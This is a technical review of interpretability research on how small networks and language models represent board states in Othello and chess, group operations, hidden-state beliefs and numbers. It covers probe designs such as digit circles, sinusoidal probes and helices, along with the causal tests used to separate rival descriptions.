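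To see how common such rules are, the same paper tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-predicted neurons with their trees preserved most of the network's accuracy, while removing those neurons reduced it sharply.

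In a more targeted test, researchers chose one pattern of three squares that makes a given move legal and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to that pattern. For moves outside the central 4 × 4 squares, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of control positions, where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons are clearly specific to their patterns, but switching them off usually didn't reduce the move's probability this much, so the network must have other ways of recognising the move.

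No single component seems to apply the rules of Othello across the whole board, which supports the view that the network uses local rules. Approximate rules would also explain why the network makes mistakes. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling its predictions, 115 contained an illegal move.

One reply is that any fast parallel computation would look like this. With only eight layers, the network has to check many parts of the board at once, and an exact program limited to eight layers would also consist of many small checks. Looking at the checks one at a time can't show whether a compact procedure generates them all.

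The other reply is that the network can have both local rules and a board model. It may use the rules to work out the board, while "mine", "yours" and "empty" describe the result that later layers use. Baldwin's whole-board substitution supports this view, because it replaced whatever the earlier rules had written into the current vector with a board, and the network still produced mostly legal moves. This reply seems right to me only for the middle of the game, since in late positions there are ways to reach a legal move without first working out the full board.

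### Other networks and other games

Much of this evidence comes from one network, or from close copies trained on random games. Hazineh and colleagues confirmed in their own networks that the linear representation steers the choice of moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, every model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time.

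They then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. On random games, the cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 0.73 to 0.97, which they regard as stronger evidence for a learned board than the probing results. But these comparisons used models trained on only 20,000 games, whose top-ranked moves were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time. An accurate board shared by the models is unlikely to explain the similarity when they play this unreliably. Any other variable they share, such as the number of moves played, would also raise the similarity. The method compares whole representations without identifying the variables they encode, so it can't show whether the models encode colour or ownership.

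Networks trained on human games seem to follow the rules less reliably. Li and colleagues trained another copy of their network on championship games, and its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, far more often than the original's. Cao and colleagues cite a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of that network's moves with other legal ones also usually made its games invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

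Different teams have edited the Othello network's internal board representation in several ways and obtained the predicted moves, which is strong evidence that the network encodes ownership linearly and uses it to choose moves. The complete computation is still unknown. Researchers have traced how the network identifies empty squares and described many individual rules for ownership, but nobody has combined these rules into a replacement that reproduces the whole representation, including its errors.

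## Comparing rival descriptions of other small trained networks

Othello is a convenient test case because anyone who knows the rules can compute the rival variables, colour and ownership, for every position. Researchers can also compute rival variables from known rules for chess, composing permutations, and random processes with a hidden state. In all three settings, small networks have more than one plausible description, and the rules let researchers check how well the evidence distinguishes between them.

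### Colour and ownership in chess

In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in records of chess games, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Linear probes sorted each square into 13 classes: empty, or one of six types of piece in either colour. A probe for white and black pieces, trained on both players' turns, reached 86% accuracy. Probes trained on only one player's turns reached between 98.0% and 99.2%, depending on the network, compared with about 71% for probes on networks with random weights. Karvonen concluded that the network encodes pieces as "mine" and "yours", as the Othello network does.

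But as in Othello, each colour always has the same owner within one player's turns. Karvonen collected White's turns by reading the activations at the full stop after each move number, where White always moves next. The high accuracy therefore shows that the network tracks the board, but not whether it does so by colour or by owner. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) say that linear probes succeed only for "mine" and "yours", but they too measured the board only at full stops.

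The probe trained on both players' turns was less accurate. If the network encoded colour along the same directions throughout the game, pooling the turns should have lowered accuracy very little, so the code seems to change with the turn, as an ownership code would. But White's turns come after a full stop and Black's after a space, and a network might also store the board differently at different characters. Training one mine/yours probe on both players' turns could rule this out, as could checking whether the direction for a white pawn on White's turns matches the direction for a black pawn on Black's, but Karvonen reports neither test.

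The colour probe also did much better in chess than in Othello, where it barely beat a random-network baseline. One likely reason is that chess pieces never change colour and often stay on their own side of the board, so a probe for a square in White's back row will usually be right if it predicts "white" whenever it detects a piece. Much of the board can be predicted from starting positions alone. Karvonen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the board from the first layer, which holds very little information about it. The F1 score was 0.52 out of 1 when they counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they left those pieces out.

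Better evidence for a code that depends on the player comes from a feature that a sparse autoencoder found without colour labels. The feature responds to a knight on e2 or e7. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back row, which is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is. If so, the network flips the board as well as labelling pieces "mine" and "yours". That would make sense in chess because white and black pawns move in opposite directions, so the same rules fit both players only if the board flips with the player. A probe for "mine" and "yours" on fixed squares would then have the wrong labels too. But this is a single feature, and they interpreted it by eye.

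Other chess networks seem to encode colour in a form that is easier to read. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) kept the labels white and black on every turn, and its linear probes matched or beat Karvonen's accuracy. Some of those probes were trained jointly with the network, which could have pushed it towards those labels. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) also used fixed colours and pooled both players' turns, and its probes peaked at about 95% accuracy. Both networks read moves in a notation that gives the starting square as well as the destination, which may make it easier to follow a piece and its colour.

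Editing the networks' activations has not settled which description is right. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction for the piece the network was about to move. The share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from about 41% to 92%. Davis and colleagues did the same with their white/black probes, and the probability the network assigned to legal moves rose from about 41% to 88.8%. As in Othello, the turn is fixed during each edit, so both descriptions predict the same moves. Davis and colleagues also found that the direction for a piece is roughly the sum of a direction for its type and one for its colour. Subtracting it could therefore remove a pawn mainly through the "pawn" part, even if the colour part were poor.

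More specific chess concepts can also be hard to distinguish from related ones. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies absolute pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its own king. A linear probe detected pins in a 270-million-parameter network, and patching along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of positions. However, the controls, including a direction for a broader concept, cast doubt on whether the change was specific to pins.

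### Matrices and cosets in permutation networks

A group is a set of operations in which any two combine to give another and each has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects form a group. In the experiments, a network with one hidden layer receives two permutations, a and b, and has to output ab, the result of doing b first and then a. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which follows the same set-up, trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and tests on the other 8,640. The test pairs are new combinations of permutations seen in training, so the network has to learn the rule for combining them.

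Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks turn permutations into matrices. For example, three cards have six permutations, and each can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 in row j, column k if the permutation moves the card in position k to position j, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the matrices for permutations a and b gives the matrix for ab. An assignment of matrices with this property is called a representation of the group.

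The network then scores each candidate answer c:

score(c) = tr(MₐM_bM_c⁻¹)

Here M is the matrix for a permutation, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the card example, the score is the number of cards that ab and c move to the same position. The right answer scores 3, and the other five score 1 or 0. Chughtai and colleagues describe the networks in terms of irreducible representations, which do not split into smaller ones. The right answer still has the highest score when these are used.

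Their main network, trained on five objects, relied on two of these. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and keeping only this part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%. The embeddings could have varied in 120 dimensions but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard matrix. Removing the components that the theory predicted destroyed performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

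Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and described the networks differently. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the two permutations of three cards that leave card 1 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. The cosets of this subgroup sort the six permutations into three pairs by where they move card 1.

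Suppose a pair of neurons has to detect whether ab moves card 1 to position 3. Let q be the position to which b moves card 1, and let p be the position from which a moves a card to position 3. The answer is yes exactly when p = q. Give positions 1, 2 and 3 the values v = 2, 0 and −2. The neurons can then compute

ReLU(v(p) − v(q)) + ReLU(v(q) − v(p)),

which is zero only when p = q. If b swaps the first two cards and a swaps the last two, then p and q are both 2, the sum is 0, and card 1 does end up in position 3. If b does nothing, q is 1, the sum is 2, and card 1 ends up elsewhere. Enough such pairs of neurons, covering different cards and positions, identify ab completely.

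Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron used a small set of values, one for each coset of some subgroup. They also tested the proposed circuit with causal experiments.

The two descriptions are closer than the dispute suggests, because each can be translated into the other. In the card example, the entry in row 3, column 1 of the matrix for ab is 1 exactly when ab moves card 1 to position 3. Each matrix entry therefore records whether ab belongs to a particular coset. A network built from these coset neurons would also pass a test of whether its embeddings lie in the dimensions that the matrix theory specifies.

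The values of individual neurons better distinguish the two accounts. A neuron that took an arbitrary weighted sum of the standard matrix's entries could have a different value for each of the 120 permutations. Only the coset account predicts that neurons will take just a few values. For the sign, the two accounts are equivalent, because the even and odd permutations are the two cosets of a subgroup, and the sign is a 1 × 1 matrix with one value for each coset.

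*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both teams left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained, and offers an account that combines theirs. It tests this account by building compact proofs from it, which guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. The proofs succeeded for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which they failed did not fit the combined account, so no single description covers every trained network, even on this small task.

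### Hidden states and beliefs about them

A hidden Markov process has a state that nobody sees, which changes at random and produces visible symbols. Suppose a machine has two settings, A and B. It prints 1 with probability 0.8 in setting A and 0.2 in setting B, and otherwise prints 0. After each symbol, it switches setting with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 1 can apply Bayes' rule:

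P(A | 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that the machine is now in setting A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probabilities (0.74, 0.26) are the observer's belief state. After a second 1, the probability of setting A rises to about 0.84. Setting A is the most likely setting both times, but the chance that the next symbol is 1 rises from 64% to 70%. A network that stored only the most likely setting would not capture this difference.

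The belief state contains everything that past symbols reveal about future ones, so in theory a good predictor should encode it. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested this with a process that has three hidden states. A belief state for this process consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The researchers computed this fractal from the process alone, then trained a transformer on the symbols and found a two-dimensional part of its residual stream that closely matched the fractal. The match was closer when prediction error was lower.

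Probing for the hidden state itself would have been misleading, because after a single 1, even a perfect observer of the two-setting machine identifies the current setting correctly only 74% of the time. A researcher who saw 74% probe accuracy might conclude that the network represents the setting badly, when the network could be as accurate as is possible from the symbols.

Training a linear probe on the true states instead of the beliefs might not change its weights. Under squared error, the best prediction of a 0-or-1 label is the probability that the label is 1, so with enough data, probes trained this way on either set of labels learn the same weights. Their scores still differ, because only a comparison with the computed beliefs separates the network's errors from the randomness of the process.

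Naming the variable in advance also made the test harder to pass, since the researchers could not adjust the predicted fractal to fit the activations. But it did not rule out every rival description. In the two-setting machine, the chance that the next symbol is 1 equals 0.2 + 0.6 × P(A), so any network that encodes the belief linearly also encodes this chance linearly. A better test uses processes where different beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later symbols, so that the two variables can be distinguished.

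### From small networks to large models

The case for carrying over to large models is strongest for belief states, because the theory applies to anything that predicts a sequence. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models prompts made of symbols from 40 hidden Markov processes. At the best layer for each combination of model and process, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the belief states. The belief states can therefore be decoded from the models' activations, but the models may not use them.

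*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text closer to ordinary language, with eight planted hidden states. The model's beliefs were a noisier version of an ideal observer's. One control model could predict the current state better than chance, yet a probe recovered the observer's beliefs poorly from its activations. Having some information about the state is therefore not enough for a probe to recover those beliefs well.

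Both experiments depended on a process the researchers had chosen. For ordinary text, nobody knows the full hidden process, so nobody can compute the ideal beliefs to probe for. Davis and colleagues make a similar point about chess, whose rules supply obvious concepts to probe for, while natural language has a vast range of plausible ones.

Specific findings may not transfer even between small networks. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on the same group used different representations depending on the random seed, although they all seemed to follow the same general method. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory to arbitrary finite groups, but according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still discover which representations a network uses only after training it. Studying a small network can suggest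 a variable to look for in a large model and show which tests can't distinguish that variable from its rivals, but researchers still have to test the large model itself.

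## Changing the probe's shape for numbers in language models

In Othello, researchers made progress by changing the probe's labels. With numbers, the correct label is hardly in doubt, since a probe reading the number 833 should return 833. Researchers disagree about how precisely language models encode numbers, and their answers have depended on the probe's form.

### One weighted sum for the logarithm

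In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested whether a single weighted sum of the activations gives a number's size. They gave two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B 9,000 addition questions with numbers 2 to 10 digits long. Their linear probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number because the raw values span too wide a range for an ordinary fit.

The linear probe's predictions correlated closely with the true logarithms at every layer, but they came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might encode numbers nonlinearly or imprecisely. A probe with a hidden layer did no better, so they concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. They also suggested that it loses some information, which would cause errors in later calculations.

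The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the numbers differ so much in length. A probe that used only the number of digits, and always predicted the average logarithm for that length, would explain about 99% of the variance in the logarithms but come within 1% of the true number only about once in a hundred tries. The actual predictions did form flat bands at the first layer, one for each length, but by layer 10 they followed the individual numbers closely.

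The hidden layer didn't help, but that is also weak evidence. Both probes had a single output and were trained to minimise squared error in the logarithm. Reading 12,345 as 12,346 changes the logarithm by only about 0.0001, so getting the last digits right would barely have reduced either probe's training error.

One of Zhu and colleagues' own experiments suggested that models use each digit separately. These models read a number one digit at a time, and a linear probe on each digit's token can estimate the value so far, such as 56 at the second digit of 5678. Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on 5678 + 1234 and, at the second digit, copied in activations from a run on 9999 + 1234. The model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, so only the second digit had changed. If the model had used the value so far, 5678 would have become 9978 and the answer would have been 11212.

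### Errors that change one digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts with the mistakes models make. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so it writes a three-digit answer in one step. When the correct sum is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834.

On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of the model's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. If the model held the total as a slightly noisy quantity, its wrong answers would cluster around the right one, and for a total of 833, it would answer 834 more often than 633.

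They also asked which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. If numbers were encoded as noisy quantities, a difference in the hundreds should be the easiest to judge. But accuracy was lowest for the hundreds, at 92%, compared with 94% for the units and 97% for the tens.

These errors are only indirect evidence about the encoding, because a model that adds column by column could make them even if it stored each input as a single quantity and extracted the digits later.

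### Reading digits from a circle

Levy and Geva next trained a separate probe for each digit position. The probe's target for a digit t in base b is a point on a circle:

circle(t) = [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

In base 10, each step from one digit to the next turns the point by 36°, and 9 sits next to 0. The probe computes two weighted sums of the activations, one for each coordinate. The angle of the resulting point, divided by 36° and rounded, gives the digit. These are the targets for 375:

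| Position | Digit | Angle | Target point | Opposite point | Digit there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3 | 108° | (−0.31, 0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | 8 |
| Tens | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, 0.95) | 2 |
| Units | 5 | 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

If the tens probe outputs (−0.25, −0.90) instead of the exact target, the angle is about 254°. Dividing by 36 gives about 7.1, which still rounds to 7. The angle can be wrong by almost 18° before the digit changes.

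A single weighted sum recovers digits poorly from this code, for the same reason that it cannot recover the hour from a clock hand. The points for 0 and 9 are neighbours, so the best weighted sum predicts about 3.5 for 0 and 5.5 for 9. If the activations held only three such circles, a linear probe for the values 0 to 999 would explain only about 63% of the variance. As with the clock, a linear probe with a separate output for each digit would avoid this problem.

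Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 integers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onwards. In Mistral's best layer, their accuracy was 100%. The probes also decoded the number words from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama with up to 68.6% accuracy, although they were trained only on numerals.

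Probes for other bases did much worse, and most scored no higher than 20%. Probes for base 5 did better than most, perhaps because a number's last digit in base 10 determines its last digit in base 5. Treating the whole value as one digit in base 2,000 gave an accuracy below 1%.

That last figure is an unfair test of whether the model encodes the value, because 2,000 points on a circle are so close together that an error of 0.09° changes the answer. Bases such as 9 and 11 are a fairer comparison because they allow about as much error as base 10. The probe scores much lower in those bases, which shows that it succeeds in base 10 because the digits match the model's code, not just because the points are far apart.

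Levy and Geva point out that a digit code is also less sensitive to small errors. If a model stores 120 as a quantity, a 1% error turns it into about 121. The same error in each digit's position on its circle would leave all three digits unchanged.

### Flipping a digit

If the model encodes digits on a circle, reversing the signs of a digit's two coordinates should turn its point by 180°, which is five steps. A 7 should then become a 2, so editing the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. Levy and Geva tested this on Llama 3 8B with prompts such as "375 + 0 =", editing the activations for the first number at layer 3.

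The answer changed exactly as predicted for 15% of edits to the hundreds digit, 10% of edits to the tens digit and 15% of edits to the units digit. About half of the results were close to the intended number. Edits along a linear probe's direction, adjusted to produce a particular number, produced that number less than 1% of the time.

These results support a causal role for the digit circles, but they don't show that the circles fully explain how the model represents numbers. Levy and Geva made the reversed component 19 times its original size, the largest scale at which the model still answered with a number. Even then, most edits missed the exact target. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also encode the number in other ways, or that some information moves to later tokens before layer 3.

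### Four probes for the same embeddings

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) tests several probe shapes on the same vectors, the input embeddings of the tokens 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. An input embedding is a token's vector before any layer has changed it. A model has only one such vector per number, so each probe had to be tested on numbers that probe had not been trained on.

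The four probes computed:

- a weighted sum for the value;
- a weighted sum for the logarithm, converted back to a value;
- a score for every integer, using a fixed table of sines and cosines;
- a score for every integer, using a fixed table of binary digits.

The last two have the same structure. If x is the embedding and s(n) is the table's row for the integer n, then

score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x),

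where training sets the two matrices W. The table has a row for every integer, so the probe can recognise 42 even if it has never seen the embedding for 42.

A simplified version shows how waves can pick out a number. Suppose the embedding of m contains the sine and cosine of m for waves with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000. Multiplying these by the corresponding entries for n and adding them up gives

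cos(36°(m − n)) + cos(3.6°(m − n)) + cos(0.36°(m − n)).

If m is 42, then 42 gets the maximum score of 3, and 43, 52 and 142 each score about 2.81. The highest-scoring wrong numbers are therefore off by one step in one digit, much like the errors that Levy and Geva found in addition.

The sinusoidal probe beat the other three and decoded held-out numbers almost perfectly in nearly every model. The binary probe also had an output for every integer but did worse, so the extra outputs alone do not explain the sinusoidal probe's success. Kadlčík and colleagues also tested the probes on random vectors and on the real embeddings shuffled among the numbers, and accuracy was zero in both cases.

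In the shuffled control, each number still has its own distinct vector, so a later layer could still learn to tell the numbers apart. But shuffling removes the regular pattern from one number to the next, which the probe needs in order to decode unseen numbers. High accuracy on the real embeddings therefore shows that this pattern exists, not just that the vectors are distinct.

The result from the sinusoidal probe counts against the claim that one direction in the activations carries a number's exact value. Kadlčík and colleagues see it as contradicting the broader claim that models encode numbers linearly, but the sinusoidal probe is itself linear, because each of its scores is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries.

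### What the low scores showed

The earlier low scores showed only that one weighted sum could not recover exact numbers. Zhu and colleagues considered the possibility that the models represented numbers only imprecisely, and later work often assumed it. There was already reason to doubt this, because Mistral-7B answered most four-digit additions correctly, which it could hardly have done without exact digits somewhere in its activations.

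The same caution applies to the sinusoidal probe. It did badly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings have little of the usual wave pattern, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any other model in the comparison except Phi 4. Its embeddings may follow a pattern that none of the four probes can read, or they may follow no useful pattern if the first layers convert each token into a better form. Either way, the probe's low score is a poor measure of how precisely the model handles numbers.

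In other models, a low score for a particular number sometimes did indicate a problem. The sinusoidal probe misread only four embeddings in Llama 3 1B, those for 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues froze the probe and adjusted these four vectors until it read them correctly. The error rate on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. They describe the experiment as anecdotal in scale, but it shows that the probe detected a property of the embeddings that affects arithmetic.

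The cause of the errors this model made before the repair is less clear. Its addition test used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could appear, and it would be in about 0.4% of pairs. Pairs containing 4 accounted for 4.6% of the errors, over ten times the share expected by chance. In subtraction, misread numbers should appear in about 0.6% of pairs, but those pairs accounted for only 0.4% of the errors. Badly encoded inputs therefore seem to explain some of this model's addition errors but none of the excess in subtraction.

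### Other layers and other contexts

Embeddings are only the starting point, so Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, probed every layer of six models. Their probe learns the frequency, height and offset of each wave instead of taking them from a fixed table. They collected activations from ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and tested the probes on held-out numbers. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases and was lowest mainly in the first and last layers.

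A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the other middle layers too, so the way the model encodes numbers changes little between them. The choice of training text mattered more than the choice of layer. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text. Earlier studies had used only arithmetic prompts or isolated numbers, so their probes may have learned features of those prompts along with the numbers.

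Štefánik and colleagues also found that a general-purpose tool underestimated how much information about a long number's earlier tokens remains in its last token. The tool, TunedLens, translates activations into predicted words. It recovered number tokens at most two steps back, with about 50% accuracy, while the sinusoidal probe recovered the token one step back with 99% accuracy. The probe also worked for longer numbers, but its accuracy dropped quickly once they had more than three tokens.

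When the researchers applied their own probe to days of the week and months, every error fell on the first item in the list, such as Monday. When they reversed the list, the errors moved to the new first item, Sunday. A model's encoding of Monday can't depend on how researchers number the days, so the fault was in the probe. Reordering the labels is easy and would be worth doing before attributing any probe's errors to the network.

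The follow-up excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, so it did not retest OLMo 2 32B. Size alone is unlikely to explain that exception. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, with one output for each possible remainder. The probes were nearly perfect on models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The remainder after division by 10 is the units digit, so these results also confirm that a linear probe can read digits when it has enough outputs.

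Fu and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake, inferring a usable digit code from the waves alone. A Fourier transform measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at each period, and every language model they examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Even a count of how often each number appears in the training text had these peaks. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but they could not recover remainders from it with probes at all.

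The peak shows only that the average embedding differs from one final digit to another. The embeddings of numbers that share a final digit may still vary so much that the groups overlap, and Fu and colleagues proved that this can happen however large the peak is. Researchers therefore need to measure a probe's accuracy on held-out numbers as well as plot the waves.

### Magnitude alongside the digits

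Models may still encode a number's overall size. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), Yuchi, Du and Eisner used linear probes to recover the logarithms of numbers in both ordinary and scientific notation. For Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. They attribute the lower error to the probes overfitting the prompts' format.

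Such a code can distinguish 300 from 3,000 but not 570 from 580. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the probe's estimates was no better than guessing. Yet the same models could compare two numbers written in the same notation without error, so they must have contained more precise information than this probe recovered.

The magnitude direction also has some causal effect. Zhu and colleagues shifted activations along it in six consecutive layers, and Mistral-7B gave a larger answer up to 73% of the time. They counted any larger answer as a success, which is much easier to achieve than the specific numbers required in Levy and Geva's test. The two results are compatible if this direction encodes a rough size and other parts of the activations encode the digits.

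Researchers also disagree about whether the spacing of magnitudes is linear or logarithmic. Part of the dispute is over what "linear" describes. Zhu and colleagues' probes were linear functions of the activations, but they predicted the logarithm of each number, so their success is compatible with logarithmic spacing.

The spacing that researchers find between numbers also depends on how they choose the direction to measure along. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured how much the gap between groups of numbers grows with each tenfold increase in size. Even spacing would give a factor of 10, and logarithmic spacing a factor of 1. When they projected Mistral-7B's activations onto the direction of greatest variation, ignoring the numbers' values, the factor was 1.05. When they chose a direction for how well it tracked the values, the factor was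 14.87, with a wide margin of error. The second method favours even spacing because it picks a direction to match the raw values.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared distances between activations and also found roughly logarithmic spacing. Differences in log-magnitude explained 55–63% of the variation in these distances, while differences in the number of digits explained 8–15%. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but secondary.

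This comparison provides little evidence about digit circles, because the number of digits is a different variable from the digits themselves. The test also used only 26 numbers. Of the 17 above 9, all but one end in 0, so those 16 would share the same point on a units circle, which could hardly have affected the distances between them. Running the same analysis on every integer from 0 to 999 would be a much better test of which component is larger.

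### Similar strings and similar quantities

A model that encodes both digits and magnitude should treat two numbers as similar if they are close in value or share digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with a logarithmic measure of numerical distance and with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other.

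Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variance in the ratings, and edit distance alone about 21%. Together they explained 73%. Marking the numbers as strings in the prompt raised edit distance's share and marking them as integers lowered it, but the ratings still reflected both distances in each case. Linear probes could also decode both distances from the activations of Llama-3.1-8b.

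The mixture also affected decisions. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a compound at 785 parts per million and offered test tubes with 685 and 791. The second is closer in value, but the first shares two digits with the target. On problems like this, Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube 37% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47% and 0.41%.

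The problem also occurs in embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector so that software can compare texts. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested 24 of these models. In 19 of them, the similarity between two numbers' vectors matched how similar the numbers were as strings more closely than how close they were in value.

Digit circles could produce this kind of error. If the three circles are the same size, 785 is 0.62 units from 685, because only the hundreds digit changes, by one step. It is 2.0 units from 791, because the tens digit changes by one step and the ones digit by four. A model that compared the numbers using only the circles would therefore choose the wrong tube.

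But Marjieh and colleagues did not test edit distance against circular distance, which is a different variable. Both 685 and 285 are one edit away from 785, but on the hundreds circle 6 is next to 7 and 2 is opposite it. Comparing the models' ratings for many such pairs, after controlling for numerical distance, would show whether the ratings depend on shared characters or on positions on the digit circles.

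## Tracing how number codes are used in addition

Levy and Geva could turn a 7 into a 2 by flipping the digit's circular code, but at most 15% of their edits produced exactly the intended number. Such edits show that periodic features affect the answer, but they don't show how a model uses those features to add. Later studies tried to trace the whole calculation, from the code for each number to the answer.

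### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They first looked at how GPT-J encodes single numbers after its first layer. A Fourier transform showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The direction of greatest variation also rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. They therefore put magnitude and periodic features into one formula:

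h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the vector for the number a, and C is a table of weights fitted by linear regression. With only one period, the points would form a helix, climbing steadily while going round a circle, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four periods a generalized helix.

The researchers used their judgement in choosing some of these periods. They chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, probably because a wave of period 2 does not fit a whole number of times into 361. They kept period 2 because it helped in their later causal tests.

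### Adding angles

They propose that the models add with the "Clock" algorithm, which an earlier study led by Neel Nanda had described in small networks. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the hand turns through the sum of two angles. A network that stores each angle as a cosine and a sine can add two angles with these identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

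Take 27 + 48. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 27 is at 252° and 48 is at 288°. Their coordinates are (−0.31, −0.95) and (0.31, −0.95). The identities give −0.10 − 0.90 = −1 for the cosine and −0.29 + 0.29 = 0 for the sine. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, or five steps, so the answer ends in 5. The other circles work in the same way:

| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 48 | Angle for the sum | What it shows |
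|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | Its last two digits are 75 |

On the last circle, 74 and 76 are only 3.6° from 75, so a little noise would change the answer if the model used that circle alone. The faster circles separate these neighbours widely. None of the four circles can distinguish 75 from 175, so that information has to come from the linear term or from something outside the helix.

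Adding numbers using only their positions on a straight line would require those positions to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors that explained 99.7% of the variance, then added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

### Clock and Pizza in small networks

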